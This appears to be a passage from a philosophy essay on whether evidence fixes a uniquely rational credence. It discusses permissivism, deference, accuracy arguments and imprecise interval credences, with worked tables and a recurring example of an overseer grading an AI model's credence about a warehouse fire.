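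Surrogates can also divide up the work of inquiry. They can collect different evidence, report their conclusions and forget the details, which is useful because nobody can remember all their evidence. They can also share the reasoning, as when you accept Fermat's Last Theorem on Andrew Wiles's word without following the proof.

The argument needs uniqueness because surrogates must reach the same view from the same evidence. If permissivism is true, a perfectly rational speaker may use rules that lead to a different view from yours, so even if everyone were rational, you would have to ask about a speaker's rules before relying on what they said. Dogramaci and Horowitz accept that a moderate permissivism, which allows only slight differences, wouldn't make rational people downright unreliable. But it would make the word "rational" less useful than uniqueness would, and they conclude that uniqueness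 best explains why it is so useful.

That last step is doubtful, because a practice can be very useful without being as useful as possible. The value of calling people rational therefore may not show whether the standard is a single credence or a narrow range. Needing a shared standard also doesn't imply that only one standard is correct. Drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, but it could be either side. Similarly, two communities could follow different rules of reasoning, with trustworthy testimony within each. Each might call the other irrational, and the benefits of coordination wouldn't show that either was right.

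### Exact standards, strict teachers and other objections

One of the four objections Dogramaci and Horowitz answer is that a permissivist could trust a circle of friends who share her rules and still call some outsiders rational. They reply that in practice we tend to withhold trust and the word "rational" together. For example, you distrust your sister's views on politics and say Fox News has brainwashed her, while she distrusts your views on driving in bad weather and calls you paranoid. They add that the permissivist would have to keep track of two groups, the trustworthy and the merely rational, and it is unclear why she should bother with the second. But people do sometimes seem to keep track of both. An atheist might think the local priest is rational, yet not defer to him about miracles.

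Another objection is that nobody could know that some evidence requires a credence of exactly 0.53629. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that it would be at least as hard to know where a permitted range begins and ends. They also suggest that defenders of uniqueness can work out what they would believe if they had the evidence and count that as the rational response. This method is easy to apply, but it produces agreement only among those who already reason alike. In the warehouse fire case, it would lead the model to call 0.6 the rational credence and the overseer to call 0.4 the rational one.

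A related worry is that an exact standard would be too hard to enforce. A company can easily make its employees wear khaki trousers, but enforcing one brand, cut and colour would be much harder. Perhaps we would likewise do better to get people into roughly the right range of credences. Dogramaci and Horowitz answer that, unlike trousers, credences are all equally available, so nobody needs to shop around for them.

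A strict standard may be worth having even if it is harder to enforce. The argument for this is an analogy with a teacher's rubric for grading papers. Hardly anyone gets an A+, and lowering the standard would make life easier for everybody, but the teacher would get worse papers. This is a good argument for high standards. However, two very different papers can both deserve an A+, so a strict rubric can still be permissive. A permissivist can agree that the standard should stay high and deny that only one credence meets it.

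The remaining objection is that if you and I reasonably weigh James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, differently, it seems I could call your belief rational without sharing it. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that calling your belief rational means being ready to adopt it on your word. If I am ready to adopt beliefs based on several ways of weighing the aims, I must think that I have several rational options myself, and many permissivists don't want to say that. The reply works only if calling a belief rational commits me to adopting it.

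### Deferring and planning

Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, make that assumption explicit. They propose that if you judge someone's belief to be rational, and don't think you have relevant evidence that they lack, you should adopt the belief yourself. Suppose two forecasters with the same evidence put the chance of rain at 0.4 and 0.6, and you have no evidence that they lack. If you judge both credences to be rational, you should adopt both, which is impossible.

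Greco and Hedden also ask why a permissivist would want to defer. Suppose you know that an expert cares more about simplicity than you do and less about explanatory power. If you adopted her credence, you would in effect swap your standards for hers. You could defer only to rational people who share your standards. But then you would treat other rational people the same way as irrational ones, and the word "rational" would no longer help you decide whom to trust.

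Thorstad, in *Permissive metaepistemology*, answers the charge of inconsistency with a moral comparison. If two men are drowning and you have time to save only one, you may save either one, but nobody concludes that you must save both. Permissivists can likewise say that you must adopt a credence when the evidence requires it, and that when the evidence permits several, you must adopt one of them.

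This removes the contradiction but doesn't make "rational" more informative. Someone who hears only that a forecaster's credence is rational can't tell whether the evidence required it or merely permitted it. Thorstad suggests that communities could adopt norms of trust that let people defer except where deference would get in the way, as in scientific or political disputes.

Other permissivists dispute the link between rationality and deference. Meacham argues in *Deference and Uniqueness* (2018) that deference-based arguments for uniqueness need a particular kind of deference principle, and that there are reasons to reject such principles. Daoust's *Epistemic Uniqueness and the Practical Relevance of Epistemic Practices* (2017) replies to Greco and Hedden's idea that we use judgments of rationality to identify reliable informants and plan our beliefs.

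Greco and Hedden's second argument would apply even to Robinson Crusoe, who has nobody to trust. Crusoe might plan what to believe if he finds berries. If he judges that it would be rational to have a credence of 0.5 that they are poisonous, he seems to be planning to have that credence. If he judges that 0.2 would also be rational, he has two incompatible plans.

A permissivist could say that judging a credence rational only means not ruling it out, but then people who regard a rival theory as rational couldn't plan to stick to their own. For example, Phil is a palaeontologist who thinks that an asteroid and volcanoes both played a part in the extinction of the dinosaurs, and he regards colleagues who think the asteroid alone caused it as rational too. If he planned to stick to his own theory, he would be ruling theirs out.

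Perhaps Phil should instead plan to follow whatever standards he has at the time. Greco and Hedden think this would be bad for him in practice. Suppose you believe the Democrats will win an election, you are going to bet on it next week, and someone offers you a pill that would make you believe the Republicans will win. You expect the pill to lose you money, so you should want to commit yourself now to keeping your present belief. A permissivist can agree, because you expect your own standards to be the most accurate, which is also the reason Schoenfield gave for refusing White's pills. The example therefore shows that you shouldn't be indifferent between your belief and its rivals, but not that the rivals are irrational.

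Someone might object that the argument would also show that only one flavour of ice cream is rational to choose. Greco and Hedden respond that your tastes are part of your situation, so people who like chocolate and people who like vanilla are in different situations. Permissivists would like to treat standards of reasoning the same way. Greco and Hedden see a difference, because truth is a common standard of correctness for beliefs, while preferences may have no such standard.

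### Whether variety makes testimony better

Thorstad also argues that communities may get more reliable testimony in the long run by allowing some variety in how people reason. If a dozen researchers approach a problem the same way, the last few add little. Researchers who reason differently may keep working on a promising theory after early failures, or notice evidence that the others missed. Variety also protects a community against stagnation if its favourite standards turn out to be unreliable.

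He concedes that, in the short term, people with different standards may disagree widely and listeners have to examine a speaker's standards before deferring. He thinks this may be a fair tradeoff, especially since people who all share the same rules are also unlikely to form reliable beliefs early in an investigation.

The argument supports variety in what researchers work on more clearly than variety in their credences. A scientist can spend years on a theory to which she gives a credence of 0.1, because it would be important if true and few others are working on it. A community could therefore explore many theories while agreeing on how likely each one is. A better reason for tolerating different credences is that they protect the community if some of its standards are bad, but a defender of uniqueness could also tolerate them, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which standards are right.

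A listener who asks a single question and needs an answer now faces the short-term drawbacks of varied standards but gains little from the discoveries they may produce decades later.

### The truth problem

Horowitz's *The Truth Problem for Permissivism* (2019) asks whether rationality can guide people to the truth if it allows them leeway in how they respond to evidence. Palmira's *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* divides this challenge into two problems for permissivists who say that we call ways of forming beliefs rational because we expect them to lead to the truth.

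The first is that you may expect an irrational person to be more accurate than a rational one. Suppose your credence is 0.7 that it will rain and 0.3 that it won't. Ann's credences are 0.2 and 0.8, which are coherent, and a very permissive view might count them as rational. Ben's are 0.7 and 0.35, which are incoherent because they add to more than 1. The table gives the combined Brier penalties for the two claims.

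| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't | Penalty you expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| You: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1800 | 0.9800 | 0.4200 |
| Ann: 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.2800 | 0.0800 | 0.9200 |
| Ben: 0.7 and 0.35 | 0.2125 | 0.9125 | 0.4225 |
| Ben, corrected: 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.2113 | 0.9113 | 0.4213 |

You expect Ben to do almost as well as you and Ann to do far worse. If you care about accuracy and have to rely on one of them, Ben is the better choice, even though he is the irrational one.

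The second problem arises for people who know that their own case is permissive. If you think your way of forming beliefs also permits Ann's 0.2, then it permits a credence that you expect to be much less accurate than yours. That makes it hard to maintain that you call the credences it permits rational because you expect them to be accurate.

Palmira answers both problems by asking whether some alternative to a credence is certain to be more accurate, instead of how accurate you expect the credence to be. Ben fails this test because the corrected credences in the last row have a lower penalty whether or not it rains. Ann passes because no other pair of credences has a lower penalty than hers in both cases. Palmira also treats "start with any coherent prior and update by conditionalization" as a single method that people with different priors can share. You can then endorse the method, and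 accept Ann's credences as a rational result of it, without expecting them to be as accurate as your own.

The test connects rationality to truth only weakly. The table shows that irrational credences can be closer to the truth than rational ones, although Palmira writes as if they were guaranteed to be further from it. Ben is certain to do slightly worse than he would have done with the corrected credences, but if it rains he does much better than Ann. People who expect emeralds to be grue also pass the test if they are coherent. Palmira thinks the test can be extended to views that also tie credences to known chances, but these views would still permit many different credences. Learning that somebody has passed therefore gives you little reason to adopt their credence.

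### Why the aim of accuracy might favour permissivism

Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, uses the truth problem against defenders of uniqueness. She imagines a prehistoric village whose inhabitants call a belief "rotional" if it fits the methods of forming beliefs that they expect to lead to accuracy. The villagers must be able to describe these methods without words like "rational" or "ought". The methods might include learning from experience, trusting experts and preferring simpler theories.

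Rationality is permissive, because nobody's views about how to be accurate are detailed enough to settle every question. Suppose you discover a flying frog with a yellow belly, then several more. How many do you have to see before you should believe that all flying frogs have yellow bellies? You probably don't think that forming the belief after sixteen frogs would make you more accurate than forming it after seventeen.

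A missionary from 2017 then arrives with pills that make people form the uniquely rational credences. The villagers already do everything she recommends, except that their way of thinking sometimes leaves several credences open, while her pills always lead to one. The chief asks why he should expect that one to be more accurate. Evidence can mislead, so the missionary can't say that the rational credence is always the most accurate. She can say that he ought to have it, but that doesn't tell him whether it will be accurate.

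Her best argument uses strictly proper scoring rules, under which a perfectly rational person expects their own credences to be more accurate than any others. Those are the rational credences, so it seems that a rational person expects the rational credences to be the most accurate. The chief sees that this doesn't follow. You can be sure that Superman flies without being sure that Clark Kent flies, if you don't know they are the same person. Similarly, a rational person with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.6 to be the most accurate, but may not be certain that 0.6 is the rational credence.

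Thorstad adds that the missionary's argument would work for any property that singles out one set of credences. If the village gods had favourite numbers, anyone whose credences matched those numbers would expect their own credences to be the most accurate, but this would give nobody else a reason to adopt them.

Schoenfield doesn't claim to have refuted uniqueness. She assumes that rationality depends only on a person's state of mind and that it can be rational to be unsure what is rational, and she allows that there may be explanations she hasn't thought of. Still, her challenge is at least as serious as Horowitz's challenge to permissivists. If accuracy is the reason to be rational, defenders of uniqueness need to explain what the villagers would gain by taking the pills.

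### Two advisers on two mountains

In the exchange between the two sides, Horowitz and Dogramaci concede that if "rational" only expressed our expectations about accuracy, nobody could call one credence about rain in Honolulu a hundred years from now uniquely rational. But on their view, to call a belief rational is to plan to hold it on the same evidence and to recommend that others do so too. When they can't tell which credence to recommend, they say they don't know which is rational, and they hope epistemologists will discover more of the principles of rationality.

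Horowitz and Dogramaci also argue that Schoenfield's use of "rational" is unstable. Suppose you have an interval credence of [0.4, 0.7] in some claim. On a view about accuracy that Schoenfield accepts, you don't expect any precise credence in that interval to be more or less accurate than your present attitude. You may therefore call them all rational and switch to 0.6 on a whim. But once your credence is 0.6, you expect 0.6 to be more accurate than anything else, so you call only 0.6 rational. You have stopped regarding the case as permissive without learning anything about it. Such a change may be harmless in matters of taste, as when you learn to like broccoli, but they think that a standard for trusting other people should be steadier.

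They illustrate the danger with a story about two advisers on mountaintops. The advisers have similar libraries and values, but one is a permissivist and the other believes in uniqueness. Their disciples collect evidence in the valley, write their credences in notebooks and bring the notebooks back to the advisers, who mark rational credences with a gold star and irrational ones with a red cross.

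The advisers give different marks when their own credences are intervals. If the permissivist's credence is [0.4, 0.7], she gives gold stars to a disciple with a credence of 0.4 and to one with 0.7. The adviser who accepts Uniqueness doesn't know which precise credence is rational, so she gives neither disciple a mark, though she still gives red crosses to credences outside the interval.

Years later, a former disciple returns to each mountain. Both have studied the evidence for life on other planets, but they have forgotten nearly all of it and can report only their conclusions. The believer in uniqueness is eager to hear what her disciple thinks, because she gave gold stars only for ways of reasoning that she would use herself. The permissivist realises that she can't trust her disciple, because she once gave him gold stars for precise credences based on noisy astronomical data and has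 since settled on different ones.

Schoenfield replies that the permissivist could also use three marks: "required" in place of the other adviser's gold star, "irrational" in place of the red cross, and "permitted but not required" in place of the blank. The disciples on both mountains would then receive the same information. Schoenfield also sees no reason why the believer in uniqueness wouldn't drift from an interval to a precise credence over the years. Her disciples, having received no guidance, might do the same and could then end up disagreeing with her too.

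Schoenfield also objects that the red crosses won't teach people much. The believer in uniqueness in the story thinks that only precise credences are rational, but hardly anyone has precise credences about anything except coins, lotteries and weather forecasts. If the believer is consistent, she will have to give red crosses to nearly everybody.

Horowitz and Dogramaci accept this. They don't expect people to be rational very often, and the adviser can add "you're close" to a red cross. As for the three marks, they think the permissivist's wish to copy their system shows that we need a word for the one credence to recommend. They don't see what is gained by another word for credences that are merely permitted.

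### How much of the dispute is about words

Schoenfield suspects that much of it is. She gives the example of someone in Seattle who has an interval credence of [0.4, 0.7] in some claim and is thinking of moving. People in cold places tend to become more confident in the claim, though never above 0.7, and people in warm places less confident, though never below 0.4. Schoenfield thinks both sides would agree that a concern for accuracy gives this person no reason not to move to Massachusetts or Texas. She would explain this by saying that several attitudes are rational, and Horowitz and Dogramaci would explain it differently, but they would all make the same decision.

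Horowitz and Dogramaci agree that the two sides will mostly deliberate and act alike. They maintain that the choice of words still matters, because words influence how other people form beliefs and therefore how far we can trust what they tell us. Schoenfield accepts that this is a real question, but thinks it is partly empirical, so philosophers can't settle it by reflection alone. She also thinks a permissive word is worth having, to remind us that caring about the truth doesn't always force us to one conclusion. She finds this a relief, because it means we needn't always worry about arbitrary influences on our beliefs.

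The diagnosis fits well in the Seattle case, where nobody has a settled credence. It is less convincing when two jurors have precise credences of 0.6 and 0.9 and learn that they disagree. Whether each should keep their credence may depend on whether they can regard the other's as equally rational. If so, the dispute over uniqueness affects what they should think about the defendant as well as how they should describe their credences.

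### What a user learns when an overseer approves a credence

None of these philosophers discusses people who grade AI models, so applying their arguments to an overseer is extrapolation. Suppose the warehouse file permits any credence from 0.4 to 0.7, the model outputs a credence of 0.7, and the overseer certifies it as rational. The historian who asked the question hasn't read the file and must decide whether to adopt the model's credence.

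If uniqueness is true and the overseer is right, she can conclude from the certificate that the file supports a credence of 0.7, and that she would have misread the file if she had reached 0.4. Under permissivism, she can conclude only that 0.7 is in the permitted range. Perhaps she would have reached 0.4 by her own standards and been just as rational.

By those standards, 0.7 is a poor credence for her to adopt. With a credence of 0.4, her expected Brier penalty would be 0.24. Reporting 0.7 instead would add (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33. She would expect to do better by ignoring both the file and the model and saying 0.5, which has an expected penalty of 0.25. If her credence before seeing any evidence was 0.1, as the overseer's may have been, keeping it would also have an expected penalty of 0.33, so she would expect adopting the certified credence to be no better than never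 having heard of the file. Adopting 0.7 could also lead her to tell her readers that the owner probably set the fire.

She can't do this calculation without knowing what credence she would have formed from the file herself. Suppose she knows only that her credence and the model's would both fall in the permitted range, and she treats them as independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The average extra penalty is then one sixth of the squared width of the range.

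| Permitted range | Largest extra penalty | Average extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.0004 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.082 |

These figures suggest that Dogramaci and Horowitz have a good argument against very permissive views and a weak one against mildly permissive views. When the range of rational credences is as narrow as 0.54 to 0.56, a user loses almost nothing by relying on a certified credence, so the usefulness of certificates is hardly a reason to prefer uniqueness to such a mildly permissive view. When the range runs from 0.2 to 0.9, a certificate is much less useful to her, unless she knows the model's standards are close to her own.

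Believing in uniqueness wouldn't necessarily help the overseer serve the historian better. An overseer who thinks exactly one credence is rational, but can't tell which number between 0.4 and 0.7 it is, would have to leave the page blank, like the adviser on the mountain. The historian would learn more if the overseer told her that the file rules out anything below 0.4 or above 0.7.

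## Whether an interval can be the one right answer

A historian could read the whole warehouse file and still not settle on a number. She might rule out anything below 0.4 or above 0.7, but find that the file doesn't justify choosing any single figure in between. Some defenders of uniqueness would say that the interval [0.4, 0.7] is the only rational credence given the file, and that someone with a credence of 0.4 and someone with a credence of 0.6 are both being too precise.

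### A committee of probability functions

Philosophers usually represent an interval credence with a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim a precise number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, describes the set as a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If every function gives the owner's guilt more than 0.5, you are more confident of guilt than of innocence. If some give it 0.4 and others 0.7, you are not more confident of either, and you are not equally confident of both.

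When evidence arrives, you drop any function that gave it zero probability and conditionalize each of the others separately. The warehouse file has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it turns a set of priors from 0.1 to 0.28 into a set of credences from 0.4 to 0.7.

The interval only summarizes the set of credence functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that it leaves information out. If your credence is [0.4, 0.7] in guilt and [0.3, 0.6] in innocence, the two intervals don't show that the function assigning 0.4 to guilt also assigns 0.6 to innocence.

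### Why unclear evidence might call for an interval

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects interval credences but gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics about such bags and no obvious symmetry to help you choose between 18%, 54% and 91%. More computing power wouldn't help, so the problem seems to be the evidence rather than the limits of your brain.

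The philosopher James Joyce gives a more theoretical example. A factory makes coins of every possible bias, and you have one of them. Most people would say 0.5 for heads, as they would for a coin they know to be fair. Joyce thinks this answer relies on the principle of indifference, and that your credence should instead include every chance of heads that your evidence leaves open, which may mean the whole interval from 0 to 1. He objects that precise credences commit people to "extremely definite beliefs about repeated events". For example, if you treat all biases as equally likely, your credence that the coin will land heads more than 80 times in 100 tosses has to be 20/101, or about 0.2, even though you know nothing about the coin.

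Another argument for intervals comes from "sweetening". Suppose you can have a ticket that pays $100 if the owner set the fire or one that pays $100 if the owner didn't, and you have no idea which to take. Someone then adds a dollar to the guilt ticket. If your credence in guilt had been exactly 0.5, the dollar would settle the choice, but you would probably feel as stuck as before. An interval explains why. If your credence is [0.4, 0.7], the guilt ticket's value rises from $40 to $70 across the interval, while the innocence ticket's falls from $60 to $30. The guilt ticket is worth more at every point in the interval only if its bonus is more than $20, and the innocence ticket only if its bonus is more than $40.

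Evidence can act as the sweetener too. A new document that is 1.05 times as likely if the owner is guilty would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.51, but it would only move the interval to about [0.41, 0.71], which still includes 0.5. Horowitz and colleagues note that if small additions like this don't move people, a set of functions represents them better than a single function does. That lack of movement is good evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show that they think rationally. Someone with a precise credence who was unsure what it was might feel just as stuck.

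### What the interval does for uniqueness

Critics of uniqueness object that no evidence could single out a credence of 0.787 over 0.786, or one exact credence for rain in Honolulu in a hundred years. Defenders can agree and say that the evidence singles out an interval instead. This position resembles permissivism, but the two views lead to very different grades for people's credences.

| Response to the warehouse file | Uniqueness with an interval | Permissivism about the numbers from 0.4 to 0.7 |
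|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Irrational | Rational |
| 0.6 | Irrational | Rational |
| 0.9 | Irrational | Irrational |
| [0.4, 0.7] | The only rational response | May or may not be rational |

Permissivists often start from the intuition that jurors who disagree can all be reasonable. A defender of uniqueness who says that the jurors should all have had the same broad interval doesn't preserve that intuition, because, as the table shows, this makes every juror with a definite number irrational. Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, criticise this way of winning permissivists over and conclude that permissive intuitions "are not so easily co-opted".

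Intervals also appeal to anyone who wants a single rational prior. In the cube factory, indifference gave a credence of 1/2 that the next cube's side would be at most 1 cm if you described the cubes by length, and 1/4 if you described them by area. No single precise prior can treat all such descriptions alike, but Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (not the Bradley who wrote *Uniqueness and Modesty*), describes sets of priors that give this claim the interval from 0 to 1 on either description.

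An interval credence gives you a weaker kind of coherence than a precise one. With a precise credence of 0.55, you would pay anything under 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and sell the ticket for anything over 55 cents. With [0.4, 0.7], you would buy below 40 cents and sell above 70, and between those prices you needn't do either. You can still avoid any combination of bets that is sure to lose, so the weaker coherence seems an acceptable tradeoff.

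### Where the interval ends

Carr asks why the evidence in the jellyfish case should require [0.2, 0.8] and not an interval that ends at 0.80001. Forrester raises the same objection to a permitted range, and it applies equally to defenders of uniqueness who use intervals. The statistician Peter Walley, a leading advocate of imprecise probabilities, more or less conceded that an interval meant to capture your whole state of opinion takes "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory".

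Some evidence does fix the endpoints. If you know only that an urn of 100 marbles contains between 40 and 70 black ones, [0.4, 0.7] is a natural credence that the next marble will be black. But the warehouse file contains nothing like the marble count that would fix the endpoints.

If several intervals are rational, nobody has to justify choosing one over its neighbours, but uniqueness is false. Carr points out that this also undermines the argument for intervals, because a permissivist can say the same about precise credences.

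The interval might also have blurred edges. Rinard argues in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* that sets of probability functions describe people's opinions inaccurately, because of a problem like higher-order vagueness. A set either contains a function or doesn't, so it draws a sharp line where a person's opinions have none. Blurring the line raises the same problem again, because you then have to say where the blurring starts.

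Joyce's rule for the factory coin includes every chance that the evidence leaves open. This avoids arbitrary endpoints, but it can also produce intervals that never narrow.

### Intervals that never narrow

Suppose you start with a wide set of priors about the factory coin and watch it land heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. Each function in Seamus Bradley's model begins with a credence of γ that the coin will land heads. After h heads in n tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is

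(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

This is the same rule as for Beta priors, with a = γλ and b = (1 − γ)λ. So λ is the total number of imaginary tosses, and the larger it is, the less a given set of real tosses moves the credence from its starting value, γ.

A function with γ = 0.01 and λ = 1,000,000 gives heads a credence of 0.011 after the 700 heads, and one with γ = 0.99 and the same λ gives 0.990. Both would get close to 0.7 after enough tosses. But if the set has no limit on λ, it always includes functions with λ so large that their credences have hardly changed, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that it could also make your opinions depend on whether you first thought of a possibility before or after you got the evidence.

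Joyce suggested leaving out functions that start too close to 0 or 1. Aron Vallinder has pointed out that this isn't enough. If γ has to be between 0.1 and 0.9 but λ can be as large as you like, the interval will never become narrower than 0.1 to 0.9.

The philosopher Sarah Moss replies that rationality places "global" constraints on the set as a whole. Each function in the set responds to the tosses, so inspecting the functions one at a time won't reveal the fault. In her view, a rational person's set must itself be able to respond to evidence. Bradley agrees that stubbornness is the problem but thinks that, for the coin, limiting each function is enough. If λ can be at most L, the interval after h heads in n tosses runs from h/(n + L) to (h + L)/(n + L).

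| Tosses | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.06 to 0.97 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.64 to 0.73 |

So an interval can start at 0 to 1 and still narrow. But somebody has to choose L. Bradley reports Castro and Hart as arguing that people who adopt intervals to avoid arbitrary credences can't leave out priors arbitrarily, so they have to keep the stubborn ones. Bradley answers that L can reflect how much epistemic risk a person is willing to take. This is reasonable, but it means people with different attitudes to risk may have different intervals on the same evidence. Bradley accepts this, and says that requiring everyone to be equally cautious would be "too much impermissivism".

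### A fair coin with a claim painted on it

Roger White devised a puzzle in which an interval gets wider when it seems it shouldn't. You have no idea whether some claim p is true, so your credence in it is [0, 1]. White, who knows whether p is true, writes whichever of "p" and "not-p" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Then he tosses it, and it lands with "p" facing up.

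Before the toss, every function in your set assigned heads 0.5, because you knew the coin was fair. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so your credences in heads and in p must be equal. The puzzle is whether your credence in p becomes 0.5 or your credence in heads becomes [0, 1].

The coin lands with "p" up if p is true and it lands heads, or if p is false and it lands tails. A function that gave p a credence of x therefore gave "p" landing up a probability of 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which is 0.5 whatever x is. It gave a probability of 0.5x to p being true and the coin landing heads, so its new credence in heads is 0.5x/0.5 = x. Since x runs from 0 to 1 across the set, your credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole interval. This spreading is called dilation. If "not-p" had landed up, each function would have given heads 1 − x, and your credence would have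 spread just as far.

| Credence in p | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "p" lands up | Heads, if "not-p" lands up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

You can work this out in advance, so you know that you will lose your definite opinion about a fair coin whichever side you see. Reflection, the principle White used in his story about the two graduate schools, seems to require you to give up that opinion now. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs if you accept Reflection, so supporters of the account need a compelling reason to reject the principle.

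Joyce replies that once "p" has landed up, asking whether the coin landed heads is the same as asking whether p is true, and you have no idea about that. He also points out that the two results leave you with different opinions, even though the interval is the same. As the table shows, a function that gives heads 0.1 after one result gives it 0.9 after the other. If Reflection applies to the whole set of functions instead of the interval, you don't violate it, because your present credences, conditional on seeing "p", are already the ones you will have when you see it. Molinari (2024) argues in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* that people who are certain they will conditionalize should defer to their future selves in a fairly strong sense.

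That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the puzzle still has an awkward consequence. Suppose you are offered a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it didn't. Before you look at the coin, the bet has an expected gain of 50 cents on every function. After you look, it has an expected loss on the functions that give heads less than 1/3, so you may turn it down. If you think you would turn it down, you have a reason not to look, even though looking is free. The puzzle is much milder when you know something about the claim. If White painted the coin with the warehouse claim, your credence in heads would spread only to [0.4, 0.7] or [0.3, 0.6].

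### Two bets that can't lose together

Elga's main objection is also about betting. Suppose you will be offered two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. You know about both in advance, and your opinion about rain won't change in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain $5 whether or not it rains.

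If you have a precise credence of p in rain, you expect to gain 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 from Bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4, so you will take at least one of them whatever p is. Now suppose your credence is the interval [0.1, 0.8].

| Credence in rain | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5.00 |
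| 0.45 | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| 0.80 | −$5.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |

Each bet has positive expected value on some of the functions and negative on others, so it seems that you may refuse A and then refuse B. But refusing both means turning down a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do. The same argument works against narrower intervals if the stakes are adjusted. For [0.4, 0.7], each bet could lose $10 or win $12.

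You could avoid the problem by always betting as if your credence were the midpoint of the interval. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. If your credence in rain were [0.1, 0.8], a ticket paying $100 if it rains would have to be worth exactly $45 to you, which is as strange as being required to have a credence of exactly 0.45.

Another option is to use the set of credence functions to evaluate plans instead of single bets. Every function assigns a higher expected value to taking both bets than to taking neither, so this rule forbids refusing both. If you refuse A, you then have to take B, even though refusing A changed neither the weather nor the terms of B. That doesn't seem so bad. If you skip the morning train, you may have to take the afternoon one, even though you could have skipped that one instead.

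Some defenders of intervals don't think refusing both bets is always a mistake. Isaac Levi held that you needn't use the same probabilities for both choices. Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that our intuitions about such sequences of bets support intervals once we appreciate how complex those intuitions are. She also uses intervals to model rational changes of heart.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids Elga's argument by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. On a common theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every way of making it precise. "You should take at least one of the bets" therefore counts as true, because it is true for every number in the interval. But this reply is less useful to a defender of uniqueness, because if it is only vague which number is your credence, the interval is not a separate attitude that the evidence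 could require instead of any of the numbers.

### Precise credences and doubts about the evidence

Carr thinks we don't need intervals. Unclear evidence should make you uncertain which credence to have, but that doesn't make your credence imprecise. You could have a credence of 0.55 that the owner set the fire and still be quite unsure whether the file supports 0.4, 0.7 or something in between. If there is no fact about which of those numbers the file supports, it is indeterminate which precise credence you should have, but it doesn't follow that you should have an indeterminate credence.

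*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) takes an example from the philosopher Jason Konek to show how someone can be sure that the evidence is strong without knowing which conclusion it supports. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of an enormous prime, 2^82,589,933 − 1, is 1 or 3. She also knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Arithmetic settles which it is, so her evidence makes the probability that the package has arrived either 0 or 1. But she hasn't done the calculation, and a credence of 0.5 seems sensible.

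(The last digits of the powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of four. The power therefore ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package has arrived.)

If the rational credence is always the one that the evidence supports, Amy should have been certain all along, which is a lot to ask of somebody who hasn't done the calculation. An interval from 0 to 1 doesn't seem much better, since it would leave her with no view about whether to accept even very favourable odds. Carr recommends responding to doubt about what the evidence supports with a precise credence, as Amy does with her 0.5, but Amy knows that her evidence doesn't support 0.5.

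Lennertz explains this by distinguishing believing something from accepting it for a particular purpose, as you might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. Amy doesn't believe that the probability is 50%, but she can accept that figure when deciding whether to ask a neighbour to look on her porch. Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability this way counts as having a credence.

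Lennertz has also used acceptance to explain how people with imprecise credences can make decisions, and his explanation gives them an answer to Elga. Someone with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in rain could accept 0.45 for the purpose of the two bets and take both. Unlike the midpoint rule, this doesn't imply that the evidence picked out 0.45, and a different number might do just as well for another decision.

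### The same disagreement about intervals

If intervals can be defended against the bets and perhaps the painted coin, the main question for uniqueness is whether everyone with the same evidence should have the same interval. Suppose two people watch the factory coin land heads 7 times in 10. One uses a limit of L = 2 and has a credence of [0.58, 0.75] that the next toss will land heads. The other uses L = 10 and has [0.35, 0.85]. The first is more confident than not of heads, and the second isn't. They disagree on the same evidence, just as people with different priors do, and a defender of uniqueness has to say which limit is right.

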